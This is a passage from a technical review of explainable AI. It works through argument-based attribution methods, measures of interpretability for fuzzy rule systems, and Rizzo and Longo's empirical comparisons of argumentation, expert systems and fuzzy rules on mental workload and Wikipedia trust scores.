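Suppose "this patient has a high risk of dying" starts at 0.5 and has only two supporters, hypertension and cholesterol, each with a strength of 0.8. With DF-QuAD, the combined support is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.96, and the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.98. With only one supporter it would be 0.90.

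Removal therefore gives each supporter 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. The gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10. A supporter adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its Shapley attribution is the average, 0.24. All three calculations are correct, but telling a patient that "cholesterol contributed 0.08" would give a quite different impression from saying that it contributed 0.24.

One might want each attribution to equal the change caused by deleting its argument, which is a strict form of counterfactuality. One might also want the attributions to add up to the total change from the starting score, a principle called quantitative contribution existence. No method can do both in this example because the two supporters overlap. The strength rose by 0.48, but deleting either supporter lowers it by only 0.08, so attributions that match the deletions add up to 0.16. The Shapley attributions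 add up to 0.48 but don't match the deletions.

If both supporters have a strength of 1, their effects overlap completely. Together they raise the central argument's strength from 0.5 to 1, but deleting either one changes nothing, so the removal attribution is 0 for both. The gradient is also 0. The Shapley attribution is 0.25 for each, which seems a fairer account of why the strength rose, although a reader might wrongly conclude that deleting one supporter would lower it.

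The larger graph for the 60-year-old woman, with eight supporters and one attacker, comes close to this. With DF-QuAD, deleting cholesterol lowers her score of 74.9 by only 0.4 points, because the other supporters already bring the combined support close to 1. With Quadratic Energy, it lowers her score of 95.8 by 2.7 points. Replacing fuzzy rules with arguments that have numerical strengths therefore doesn't reliably give cholesterol much effect on her score.

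Naudot and colleagues point out that the right attribution depends on the question. Removal suits a doctor who wonders how much the score depends on a doubtful blood test. The gradient suits an engineer looking for a small adjustment that would change the result. Shapley attributions suit someone who wants to divide responsibility for the result, but they require the most computation. An exact calculation considers every subset of the arguments, which means 512 subsets for nine arguments and more than two quadrillion for the clinician's 51 biomarkers.

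### Sets of arguments

Naudot and colleagues extend these methods to sets of arguments, which solves the problem of complete overlap. If two supporters of strength 1 each get 0 on their own, deleting both still lowers the strength of the argument they support from 1 to 0.5, so the pair gets 0.5. Sets are also useful in Rizzo and Longo's system. Deleting the woman's hypertension lowers her score by 8.3 points and deleting her cholesterol lowers it by 5.9, which adds up to 14.2. Deleting both lowers it by 15.3 points, because the eight remaining arguments, including the reinstated age argument, have an average of 300 / 8 = 37.5.

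Two arguments that each lower a strength can raise it together. Similarly, a patient taking two drugs for the same condition might do better after stopping either one, because the drugs interact badly, but worse after stopping both.

Naudot and colleagues use a principle called consistency to rule out such reversals. If two sets of arguments both raise a strength, or both lower it, their union must do the same. The researchers tested four ways of measuring a set's contribution under five semantics. Only a gradient method, which uses the largest gradient in the set, satisfied consistency, but it violated counterfactuality, which only the basic removal method satisfied. None of the four guaranteed that the contributions would add up to the total change however the arguments were divided into groups.

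The removal method seems the best choice for checking an explanation. Its reversals are facts about the calculation, and a method that hid them would give a tidier but less accurate picture. However, a reader can't infer a group's effect from the effects of its members, so a program has to test any group that the explanation mentions.

### Explaining a change or a contrast

Patients and doctors often ask about a difference rather than a single result. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) explains why two options have changed order since an earlier calculation. In its example, someone must decide whether to buy or sell a commodity. For simplicity, strengths can be greater than 1, and the program adds the strengths of supporters and subtracts those of attackers.

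An argument about the market has a strength of 1. It supports buying, which starts at 1, and attacks selling, which starts at 5. Selling therefore wins by 4 to 2. Then three things change:

- The market argument's starting score rises from 1 to 2.
- A new objection to selling appears, with a starting score of 3.
- Another new argument, with a score of 1, attacks the market argument and supports the objection.

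The decision has switched to buying, which wins by 2 to 0. Kampik and colleagues distinguish several explanations of the switch. Either the rise in the market argument or the objection would have been sufficient on its own to end selling's lead, and at least one of them was necessary. For a change to be a counterfactual explanation, undoing it while keeping the other changes must also bring back the old order. Only the objection meets this condition, because selling would win again by 4 to 2 without it, whereas undoing the rise in the market argument would produce a tie at 1.

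These distinctions are useful because "the market changed" would be a true but incomplete answer. But they apply only when the order of the options changes. If a patient's score rises from 50 to 58 and the order stays the same, the method does not explain the rise. Kampik and colleagues write that they do not yet see a way to evaluate the method in real applications.

Yin and colleagues address questions of the form "why this rather than that?" In their introductory example, an animal has stripes and eats plants, and could be a zebra, a horse or a tiger. Every argument starts at 0.5. With DF-QuAD, "zebra" ends at 0.875 and the other two at 0.5. The reason for choosing zebra over horse should be the stripes, since horses also eat plants, and over tiger it should be the diet.

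Their method calculates an argument's attribution for each of the two options and subtracts one from the other. If attribution is measured by removing the argument, the stripes account for the whole gap of 0.375, because without them both zebra and horse would have a strength of 0.75. Without the diet, zebra would be at 0.75 and horse at 0.25. The gap would widen to 0.5, so the diet's attribution is −0.125. The diet supports zebra, but it supports horse more, because the stripes have already raised zebra's strength and left less for the diet to add. An explanation that listed everything in favour of zebra would include the diet, even though it slightly weakens the case for zebra over horse.

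Subtraction saves calculation because the contrasts add up. If a program has calculated how an argument affects the choice between an antiviral and an antibiotic, and between an antibiotic and a bronchodilator, it can add the two results to get the effect on the choice between the antiviral and the bronchodilator. With 30 possible treatments, it has to calculate only 29 contrasts instead of 870. Yin and colleagues prove that deleting an argument with a positive attribution always narrows the gap when contrasts are removal-based, so these contrasts always pass the counterfactual test, which gradient-based and Shapley-based contrasts can fail.

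The method needs two claims to compare, but a graph for a single risk score, like the woman's, has only one central argument. To answer "Why is my risk high rather than medium?", the designer would have to add "medium risk" as a competing argument with its own supporters and attackers, and then justify more starting scores.

### Arguments fitted to an opaque model

All the systems above calculate their output from the arguments, so deleting one can change the output. When a program draws an argument graph to explain a separate model, deleting an argument changes only the graph. To check the graph, someone has to make the corresponding change to the model's input, run the model and compare the two results.

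Removing an input to see whether it mattered is hard because most models need a value for every input. In a loan model, one can replace the applicant's age with the average or with a random applicant's, but the measured effect will depend on the replacement. Deleting one of the clinician's rules doesn't require choosing a replacement.

A common kind of neural network is already an argument graph, so an exact translation would pass every test of whether it matches the calculation, but it would be far too large to read. Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) developed SpArX as a compromise. It merges neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs, then presents the smaller network as an argument graph. It can produce a graph for the whole model or for a particular case.

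Suppose, as a simplified example, that two neurons feed the output with weights of +2 and −1, and a merged neuron uses their average output and the sum of their weights, +1. If the neurons' outputs are 0.70 and 0.74, the original network adds 1.40 − 0.74 = 0.66 and the merged one adds 0.72, which is close. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.3 for an unusual patient, the original adds 1.5 and the merged one only 0.6. The graph also shows a single supporter where the network had a supporter and an attacker. Grouping neurons with similar outputs makes large errors less common but doesn't rule them out for an individual patient. Even high fidelity would not show that the merged arguments are the network's real reasons, because fidelity concerns only the outputs.

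Potyka and colleagues warn in their slides on correctness and completeness that a plausible explanation may not be correct. If a program labels a picture "school bus", yellow paint and tyres look like good reasons even if the program didn't use them. A direction test can detect wrong arrows but not missing ones, so a graph with no arrows passes.

The relationships a graph leaves out often involve several features at once. If a model approves a loan for anyone with a high income or a university degree, removing either one doesn't change the decision for an applicant who has both. A graph with separate arrows from income and education correctly shows that each supports approval, but it doesn't show that each makes the other redundant.

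A feature can also raise a model's output at some values and lower it at others. In one of Potyka and colleagues' examples, a body mass index below 10 or above 30 counts differently from one in between as evidence of a weak immune system. No single arrow from "body mass index" can be correct, so they split the feature into three arguments. The clinician's rule for a body mass index of 26 to 29 avoids the problem in the same way. Potyka and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a simple graph with one argument per feature can be both correct and complete only for models they call strongly monotonic.

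Adding arguments to fill such gaps eventually makes the graph useless as an explanation. The loan example has three age groups, three income levels and two levels of education, so there are only 18 kinds of applicant. A graph with a separate argument for each kind could reproduce the model perfectly, but it would just be a table of results. How much detail to leave out depends on the reader, and formal tests can't determine it. The final wording also needs checking, because in a study with physicians the text templates replaced some of the features.

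### Argumentative language models

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman et al., 2025) combines both situations in one system. To decide whether a claim is true, a language model writes arguments for and against it and gives each a starting score. A semantics such as DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim.

A user can check every step of the calculation. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument at 0.8 and an attacking one at 0.6. Its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, so the system accepts it if the threshold is 0.5. Deleting the attack would raise the strength to 0.90. If the attack's score were 0.9, the strength would be 0.45 and the system would reject the claim. A user who disagrees with a score can change it and see how the result changes.

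This improves on asking a language model for a verdict and then for its reasons, because reasons written afterwards may not have affected the verdict. Here the arguments and their scores determine it. But the graph does not show why the model wrote these arguments and not others, or why it scored the attack at 0.6. The model may have classified the claim as true first and then scored the arguments to fit. The deletion test would not reveal this, because the calculation from the scores onwards would still be correct.

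Other tests are needed for what the graph doesn't explain. One could ask the model to score an argument again after rewording it or hiding the claim's source. If rewording moved the attack's score from 0.6 to 0.9, the verdict in the example would flip although the evidence was the same. One could also replace a sound argument with an equally fluent false one and see whether the score falls, or ask for arguments about the opposite claim and see whether the verdict reverses. With the clinician's rules, one can at least ask the clinician why high cholesterol means extremely high risk. A language model can also answer such a question, but its answer would be more generated text that needs testing.

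## Choosing a measure of explainability

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still be too long or too technical for its reader. Researchers who call one method more explainable than another therefore also rely on other evidence. They check the methods against a list of properties, count rules and arguments, measure how closely an explanation agrees with the model it explains, or study how people use explanations. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure can determine which method seems more explainable.

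### What each kind of measure can show

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- application-grounded evaluation, in which experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients;
- human-grounded evaluation, in which people, often without expertise, do a simpler task that resembles the real one;
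- functionally grounded evaluation, which involves no people and uses a formal substitute for quality, such as the size of a decision tree.

They recommend functionally grounded evaluation mainly for kinds of model that studies with people have already shown to be understandable.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that propose formal measures of explainability requiring no participants, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Few of these measures set a threshold for a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues write that such scores can't replace studies of whether an explanation helps people in practice.

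Counting rules or conditions is easy to do and repeat, but it measures only how much there is to read. On the vehicle data set, eight fuzzy rules behaved like 686 crisp (non-fuzzy) rules. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the number of equivalent crisp rules by the largest number possible, which gives 686 / 1,024 = 67% for the vehicle data and 4 / 32 = 12.5% for the iris flower data. This ratio reflects how much the rules interact, which a plain count misses, but it doesn't show that people find the iris rules easier to understand.

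Fidelity, the share of cases in which a stand-in model gives the same output as the original, suits yes-or-no decisions. For a risk score, someone must also decide how close two scores must be to count as the same. The expert system gives the 60-year-old woman a score of 53.1 and the argument-based system gives her 52.8. They agree if all that matters is whether her score is above 50, even though only the argument-based system takes her body mass index into account.

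Fidelity adds little when the explanation is a complete record of the calculation, as it can be in all the systems built from the clinician's rules. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that fidelity assumes an opaque model, and suggest using accuracy instead for models that people can read directly. Accuracy may help someone choose a model, but an accurate score isn't necessarily easy to explain. Fidelity becomes useful again when someone shortens the record for a patient.

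Studies with people can measure understanding more directly. *An operational framework for guiding human evaluation in Explainable and Trustworthy AI* (Confalonieri and Alonso-Moral, 2023) describes four tasks. Participants can rate an explanation, choose between several, use one to work out the program's output (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).

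In a forward simulation, participants might get the clinician's rules and the woman's readings, with her cholesterol changed to 6.0, and have to work out the argument-based score, which is 46.9. A correct answer would show that they understood the program, even if the score made no medical sense. In a counterfactual simulation, they might have to find a change that lowers her score from 52.8 to 50.0, such as a rise in her insulin.

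Ratings are easier to collect, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists several scales that researchers commonly use alongside accuracy and completion time. But people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites a study in which inadequate explanations of individual decisions gave people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding. Performance is less affected by this illusion, but what it measures depends on the task. Someone might recalculate a score perfectly without noticing that one of the rules is wrong.

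### The 2018 comparison

Rizzo and Longo used a checklist of six properties from earlier work, two of which they combined. They judged both systems on each property after working through the woman's case.

| Property | Meaning in the checklist | Fuzzy system | Argument-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability and post-hoc interpretability | How well people can understand the reasoning and extract information from the model | Generally intuitive, except for rescaling the readings, choosing a fuzzy logic and defuzzification | Uses the expert's terms until the semantics, which is simple if it is grounded |
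| Simulatability | Whether a person can do every calculation in reasonable time | Possible with a few simple membership functions, unlikely with complex ones or the centroid | Possible, but harder with many arguments or a complicated semantics |
| Extendibility | How easily the system can take new inputs and outputs | New rules require membership functions | New arguments require only premises and a conclusion |
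| Computational complexity | Time needed to calculate the result | Proportional to the number of rules | Between proportional and exponential, depending on the semantics |
| Algorithmic transparency | How far the method applies to new domains | Needs possibility theory and a fixed order to handle exceptions | Handles exceptions by design |

The argument-based system does better in every row except computational complexity, where Rizzo and Longo concede that the fuzzy system is at least as fast. They conclude in their abstract that argumentation can produce models with "a higher degree of explainability". In their discussion, they say more cautiously that it "might lead to" explanations that better suit both experts and non-experts.

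Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend matching the type of evaluation to the claim. A claim about what experts and laypeople understand requires a study with both groups, but Rizzo and Longo made all the judgments themselves, from one patient's data. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that developers who evaluate their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. However, Rizzo and Longo printed the steps of both calculations, so readers can judge for themselves, and included a property on which arguments do worse.

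### Problems with the checklist

Extendibility and computational complexity are not properties of an explanation. Extendibility matters to whoever maintains the knowledge base and would help a clinician who wanted to correct the program, but it doesn't help a patient understand a score.

Even for maintenance, the advantage may be small. In either system, the clinician has to decide how a new rule interacts with the old ones. A fifteenth rule could cancel any of the woman's 14 rules, or any of them could cancel it, so the clinician has 28 possibilities to consider. Drawing a membership function could be a minor part of that work, and the fuzzy system doesn't always need one, since it treats some biomarkers as true or false.

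Computing time does not measure explainability, because a program's speed does not determine how good its explanations are. Dembinsky and colleagues include efficiency among their seven criteria as a practical consideration in choosing a method. However, they also describe an older scheme by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec that treats computing time and the range of models a method can handle as properties of the method, and comprehensibility and fidelity as properties of individual explanations.

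The range of application is roughly what Rizzo and Longo call algorithmic transparency. They cite Zachary Lipton for the definition, but Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the term differently. Lipton describes three levels of transparency:

- **Simulatability** concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
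- **Decomposability** concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the learning algorithm. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on a data set nobody has seen before.

The idea of new domains may have come from the remark about unseen data. In Lipton's sense, the property can't distinguish the two systems, because a clinician, not a learning algorithm, supplied the rules. The nearest equivalent would be a guarantee of exactly one result. Grounded semantics provides this, and so does the fuzzy system if its exceptions form no loops. Preferred semantics doesn't, so on this reading arguments no longer have an advantage.

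Rizzo and Longo left out decomposability, although it best fits their point about vocabulary. "High cholesterol means extremely high risk" makes sense on its own, whereas the slope of a membership function is hard to put into words. But an expert system would do as well on this measure as an argument-based one.

Lipton also warns that parts that look intuitive can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. Averaged arguments have a similar weakness because the same argument can raise one patient's score and lower another's.

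Combining understandability with post-hoc interpretability causes another problem. Lipton contrasts post-hoc explanations with transparency because such explanations can be useful without revealing how a model works. For instance, a program might justify a diagnosis by pointing to similar patients. Rizzo and Longo discuss only how easy the calculations are to follow, so they do not judge post-hoc interpretability separately.

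Most of what remains is one objection counted three times, since they hold the mathematics of membership functions against the fuzzy system under understandability, simulatability and extendibility. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker against fuzzy systems that do not use centroid defuzzification.

Simulatability also depends on size. Lipton argues that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed for one prediction, and the woman's case, with its 14 active rules, tests only the latter. A regulator would find it much harder to understand the whole knowledge base, with its 51 biomarkers, under either method.

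### How fuzzy researchers measure interpretability

Researchers on fuzzy systems have worked on this problem for decades. Early fuzzy systems contained a few expert-written rules, and researchers assumed that people could read the rules. In the 1990s researchers increasingly generated rules from data, which made the systems more accurate but often unreadable. The introduction to the *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* (2011) concedes that fuzzy systems are not interpretable "per se" and may even become black boxes.

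In the same issue, *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) sorted the existing measures by whether they concern complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the terms in them.

For complexity, researchers count rules, conditions, input variables and membership functions. Gacto and colleagues consider the total number of conditions more complete than the number of rules, because it also reflects how long the rules are. For the meaning of the rules, one measure is consistency, which requires rules with similar conditions to have similar conclusions. Another is the number of rules that apply at the same time. These are the main requirements for the meaning of the terms:

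- **Coverage:** every possible reading belongs to at least one term.
- **Normalization:** at least one reading fits each term completely.
- **Distinguishability:** the terms for a variable are clearly different from one another.
- **Complementarity:** the degrees to which a reading belongs to the various terms add up to about 1.

Gacto and colleagues found that measures of complexity were well established but that no measure of meaning was widely accepted. Researchers still distinguish between complexity and meaning, as in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) and *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination* by Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026).

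Khaled and colleagues list several formulas for distinguishability. One of them finds the greatest degree to which any reading x belongs to two terms A and B at once:

overlap(A, B) = max over x of min(A(x), B(x))

An overlap near 0 means the terms are easy to tell apart. In Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues' example with two measurements, "low" falls from 1 at 1.12 to 0 at 4.96, while "medium" rises from 0 at 1.12 to 1 at 3.04. The curves cross at 2.4, where both degrees equal the overlap of 0.67.

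Khaled and colleagues wanted clearer terms for a system that predicts the output of a desalination process. They space three bell curves, for "low", "medium" and "high", evenly over each variable. The centres of neighbouring curves are four standard deviations apart, so the curves cross two standard deviations from each centre, where the membership degree is e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The terms are easy to tell apart, but coverage is weak because a reading halfway between "low" and "medium" hardly belongs to either. There is no accepted standard for deciding whether 0.14 is better than 0.67.

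Improving one index of interpretability may not improve another. *An empirical study on interpretability indexes through multi-objective evolutionary algorithms* (2011) compared the average number of rules that apply at once with an index of how far the rules obey laws of logic. Minimizing the first also minimized the second, but the reverse did not hold. Dembinsky and colleagues add that a measure may stop being a reliable test once designers optimize for it. Fuzzy systems face this risk because some methods for building them already optimize coverage and distinguishability along with accuracy.

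### Argument graphs by the same measures

The fuzzy indices give the argument-based system good results for the woman's case, but seldom better ones than the expert system gets.

| What the index measures | Argument-based system | Other two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the rules | 14 rules with 16 conditions, and eight attacks | The same rules, with exceptions in place of attacks |
| Complexity of the terms | 17 inputs, no membership functions | The same inputs; only the fuzzy system has membership functions |
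| Rules that affect the result together | Nine | Eight in the expert system, ten in the fuzzy system |
| Overlap between terms | None, if their ranges are separate | None in the expert system, some in the fuzzy system |

Khaled and colleagues cite recommended limits of seven input variables, give or take two, and three conditions per rule. The rules in all three systems are short enough, but 17 inputs are too many by this standard.

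The absence of overlap comes from the sharp cut-offs that supporters of fuzzy rules object to, so it does not by itself show that arguments are better than fuzzy rules.

None of these indices would detect that the clinician's word "high" had acquired a strange meaning, as it did for iron, where it covers readings that the laboratory considers normal. A misplaced cut-off can still divide the readings neatly. Gacto and colleagues also describe relative measures, which compare a system's terms with the user's own definitions and so could detect this problem. A relative measure would also suit Rizzo and Longo's claim better than a count of rules, because their argument depends on preserving the expert's language, and it could apply to all three systems.

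Consistency is harder to transfer to arguments, since argumentation is meant for knowledge that contains conflicts. A better measure would be the share of cases in which the semantics leaves the conflict unresolved. In one of the Wikipedia knowledge bases, grounded semantics left about half the editors without a score. One could also count how many attacks a reader has to follow in a row. For the woman, the longest chain has two attacks, from low insulin to the waist-to-hip ratio and from there to body mass index. A count of rules would not measure the length of these chains, even though reinstatement is probably the part of the calculation that people find least familiar.

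### Matching the measure to the purpose

No single index can establish which method is more explainable for everyone. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, note that there is little evidence about how the properties researchers measure relate to the suitability of explanations in practice. They also cite a study in which experts and end users chose the most important properties for different tasks. The rankings varied with the task, both for loans and for medical diagnosis.

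The time available to the reader also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a bedside decision requires an explanation people can grasp quickly, while someone looking for discrimination may be willing to spend hours. A full graph of attacks could therefore suit an auditor but be useless to a doctor on a ward round. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a program's explanations with ones written by people. For a risk score, that could mean asking a clinician to explain the same patient's score and testing whether the program's explanation helps readers as much.

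An appeal has further requirements. The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a rejected loan applicant who might hope to overturn the decision by contesting a flawed premise. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation based on claims that someone could prove false, and a way to change the decision if they are false. A patient could meet the first requirement by showing that the program had recorded the wrong cholesterol reading, but would also need to know how the correct reading affects the score.

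| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Audit | Share of cases, including ones near cut-offs, in which recalculating the score confirms the stated reasons |
| Appeal | Share of affected people who can find a false premise and work out how correcting it would change the score |
| Expert review | Number of deliberately planted errors that clinicians find in the rules, and the time they take |
| Lay understanding | Accuracy with which people predict the program's output for a new case, with ratings as a supplement |

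## Comparing the methods on accuracy, size and fidelity

Rizzo, Longo and their colleagues have run three large comparisons of arguments with fuzzy rules, two of which also include expert systems. All three test how good the scores are but not how explainable they are, since nobody taking part read an explanation or tried to work out a score. The results still matter for choosing a method, because a clear explanation of a bad score is of little use, and a fair test of explanations needs methods of similar accuracy.

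| Comparison | Data | Knowledge bases | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizzo and Longo, mental workload | 467 questionnaires from students, 405 from web users | Three | 8 argument-based, 8 expert systems, 48 fuzzy |
| Longo and colleagues, mental workload | 231 questionnaires from students | Three | 6 argument-based, 18 fuzzy |
| Rizzo and Longo, trust in Wikipedia editors | 4.8 million editors | Two | 12 argument-based, 8 expert systems, 48 fuzzy |

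### Mental workload

Mental workload is roughly the total mental effort a task requires, and there is no agreed way to measure it. In the first two of Rizzo and Longo's experiments, students on a research methods course filled in a questionnaire after a class. In the third, 46 volunteers did 18 tasks on Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, such as counting a cartoon character's jumps in a video while being interrupted.

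The first knowledge base has 18 rules about mental demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. These are all the ratings in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, except physical demand. The other two knowledge bases have 67 rules each and use 21 features.

Rizzo and Longo apply every method to one student's ratings. The rule for low frustration suggests a workload of 25, the rule for high mental demand suggests 70, and the expert says these two rules exclude each other. Three other rules suggest 49, 45 and 50.

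| Method | Treatment of the two conflicting rules | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system, all surviving rules | Drops both and averages 49, 45 and 50 | 48 |
| Expert system, largest group of agreeing rules | Drops both and averages 49 and 45 | 47 |
| Arguments, grounded semantics | Accepts neither and averages 49, 45 and 50 | 48 |
| Arguments, preferred semantics | Accepts each in turn and averages the results, 42.25 and 53.5 | 47.9 |
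| Fuzzy rules, centroid | Keeps both, at degrees of only 0.28 and 0.21 | 47.6 |
| Fuzzy rules, mean of maxima | Ignores both, because other rules are fully true | 50 |

(For preferred semantics, Rizzo and Longo print 53.25 and a final score of 47.75, but 70, 49, 45 and 50 have an average of 53.5.)

The six scores lie within three points of one another, so one student reveals little about which method is best. Over all the records, Rizzo and Longo used four measures:

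- the correlation of the scores with those of standard workload questionnaires;
- the error compared with the students' own rating of their workload on a single scale;
- the correlation with the time that people took over the web tasks;
- the number of pairs of web tasks, out of 153, whose scores differed by a statistically significant amount.

The next table gives the averages. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

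| Method | Correlation with questionnaires | Typical error | Correlation with time | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, preferred | 0.77 | 16.0 | 0.25 | 36 |
| Arguments, grounded | 0.76 | 16.1 | 0.24 | 32 |
| Expert system, all surviving rules | 0.75 | 16.2 | 0.23 | 31 |
| Expert system, largest group | 0.62 | 22.1 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Fuzzy rules, centroid | 0.46 | 16.8 | 0.23 | 9 |
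| Fuzzy rules, mean of maxima | 0.27 | 24.9 | 0.11 | 9 |

The last column comes from a chart of the results at the 5% significance level. The summary table in the same study has lower numbers (23, 21 and 21 for the top three rows), with no explanation for the difference, but the order is almost the same.

Arguments do best in every column, but their lead over the expert system that averages all surviving rules is tiny. In the second experiment, the expert system was slightly ahead, with a mean squared error of 283 against 284. Rizzo and Longo think the results are similar because the rules seldom conflict. With the first knowledge base, at most one rule for each rating can apply to a student. Accuracy on this task is therefore not a reason to prefer either arguments or an expert system.

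Some fuzzy systems also did better than their average. One had the lowest mean squared error in the first experiment, at 208.5, compared with 217.9 for the best argument-based system. The fuzzy system combines bell-shaped membership functions, Łukasiewicz's logic, the centroid and weights that reflect which factors each student considered most important. Rizzo and Longo nevertheless list argumentation as having the best individual model on this measure.

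None of the methods did impressively compared with outside benchmarks. In the second experiment, a plain average of the six NASA ratings had a mean squared error of 213, lower than that of all 16 models. In the third, the NASA questionnaire's own score distinguished 39 pairs of tasks, more than any model did.

The high correlations with the questionnaires result partly from how the rules were written. In most rules of the first knowledge base, the suggested workload equals the student's rating, so a time pressure of 45 suggests a workload of 45. A program that averages the surviving rules therefore does almost the same thing as the NASA questionnaire, whose score is a weighted average of the same five ratings plus a sixth, for physical demand. Agreement between the two shows that the program's scores are close to the questionnaire's, but not that they measure workload well.

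### Why arguments came out as more robust

Rizzo and Longo put more weight on robustness than on the best result. The argument-based versions gave similar results whatever their settings, while the other methods could do well or badly depending on theirs. In the first experiment, the mean squared error ranged from 218 to 273 for arguments, from 231 to 405 for expert systems and from 209 to 732 for fuzzy rules.

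Much of this comes from what the designers chose to vary. All the argument-based versions end by averaging the accepted arguments, with or without weights. Half of the expert systems instead keep only the largest group of rules that agree on a workload level, and half of the fuzzy systems use the mean of maxima. Both procedures discard evidence. Without the versions that use them, the range shrinks to between 231 and 274 for expert systems, almost the same as for arguments, and to between 209 and 322 for fuzzy rules.

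Arguments could have the same weakness. In one of their 2018 studies of mortality risk, Rizzo and colleagues built argument-based models that used only the risk level with the most support. If Rizzo and Longo had included that option in the workload study, arguments might have looked less robust. The settings they did vary, such as the choice between grounded and preferred semantics, matter little when there are few conflicts. If no arguments attack each other in a cycle, both semantics accept the same arguments.

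An average over 48 fuzzy systems estimates how well a designer would do by choosing the settings at random. That estimate is relevant to a hospital with no outcome data to test the settings on. Rizzo and Longo reasonably say that the many options make fuzzy systems harder for experts to use. But a designer who knows only to avoid the mean of maxima gets a typical error of 16.8 points, compared with 16.0 or 16.1 for arguments.

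Fuzzy rules also had a problem that better settings did not solve. In the second experiment, the scores of the centroid versions correlated at only 0.08 to 0.31 with the plain average of the NASA ratings, compared with about 0.80 for arguments. The step that groups the rules is a likely cause. With 21 features, most students will probably have at least one rule that is almost fully true for each workload level, so the grouped result looks much the same for everyone, just as four of the five risk levels reached 1 for the 60-year-old woman. A weighted average of the fuzzy rules would avoid this. Rizzo and Longo describe such systems but did not test them, and they acknowledge that other kinds of fuzzy system could do better.

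In this comparison, the argument-based systems also use a mature theory of conflict, while the fuzzy systems rely on an improvised treatment of exceptions that Rizzo and Longo added. This difference is a fair reason to choose arguments for rules with many exceptions, but it doesn't show that fuzzy degrees of truth are themselves the problem.

### A knowledge base with more conflicts

Longo and colleagues tested whether arguments have a larger advantage when rules conflict more often. They used questionnaires from 231 students on the same course. Most of these students were probably also in the first experiment of the 2020 study, so the results are not an independent confirmation.

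The first knowledge base has 18 rules. The second adds exceptions that depend on which factors the student considered more important. For example, if a student considered mental demand more important than frustration, high mental demand cancels the rule about low frustration. The third has 25 rules and many more attacks. Six of its rules describe whole profiles, such as high effort, high frustration, high mental demand and low performance, and each of the six attacks many of the simpler rules.

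The argument-based scores agreed more closely with the NASA questionnaire and the students' own ratings than the fuzzy scores did. The gap was widest for the third knowledge base, and Longo and colleagues conclude that argumentation is better suited to knowledge with many conflicts. However, they did not include an expert system, which one would expect arguments to outperform on that kind of knowledge.

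The study shows its errors only in charts, but an earlier version, *Inferential Models of Mental Workload with Defeasible Argumentation and Non-monotonic Fuzzy Reasoning* (Rizzo and Longo, 2019), gives averages. Based on 213 students, the mean squared error was 407.75 for fuzzy rules and 229.83 for arguments, which correspond to typical errors of 20.2 and 15.2 points.

The second figure is less impressive when compared with guessing. The 231 students' own ratings had an average of 53.8 and a standard deviation of 14.8. Giving every student a score of 53.8 would therefore produce a typical error of 14.8 points, slightly less than the average error of the argument-based models in the earlier version. This guess relies on knowing the average in advance, which the expert's rules did not. The models' scores also had correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 with the students' ratings, so they distinguish between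 students to some extent, which a constant guess can't do. But with errors this large, the differences between the methods are only weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

Rizzo and Longo also found no significant fall in the error with the third knowledge base, for arguments or for fuzzy rules, although it contains many more interacting pieces of knowledge. The additional attacks did make the graph harder to read.

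### Trust in Wikipedia editors

In the third comparison, each Wikipedia editor gets a trust score between 0 and 1. Rizzo and Longo used nine statistics from the Italian and Portuguese editions, such as the number of edits, the number of pages edited and the share of edits with a comment. One of their rules gives high trust to editors with at least 20 edits.

The rules and conflicts in both knowledge bases came from one author's knowledge, supplemented by some published statistics about Wikipedia. No other expert checked them, but Rizzo and Longo defend them as credible by citing this author's computer science qualifications and more than ten years of heavy internet use.

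The scores were tested against Barnstars, awards that editors give one another for valuable work. The Italian edition had 106 editors with the award and the Portuguese had 133. The main measure is the average percentage of editors without a Barnstar who rank above an editor with one. A perfect result is 0, and ties count against the award holder.

| Method | First knowledge base (few conflicts) | Second knowledge base (many conflicts) |
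|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.28 to 0.5 | 0 to 13.35 |
| Expert systems | 0.28 to 4.51 | 0 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.25 to 14.05 | 1.27 to 2.47 |

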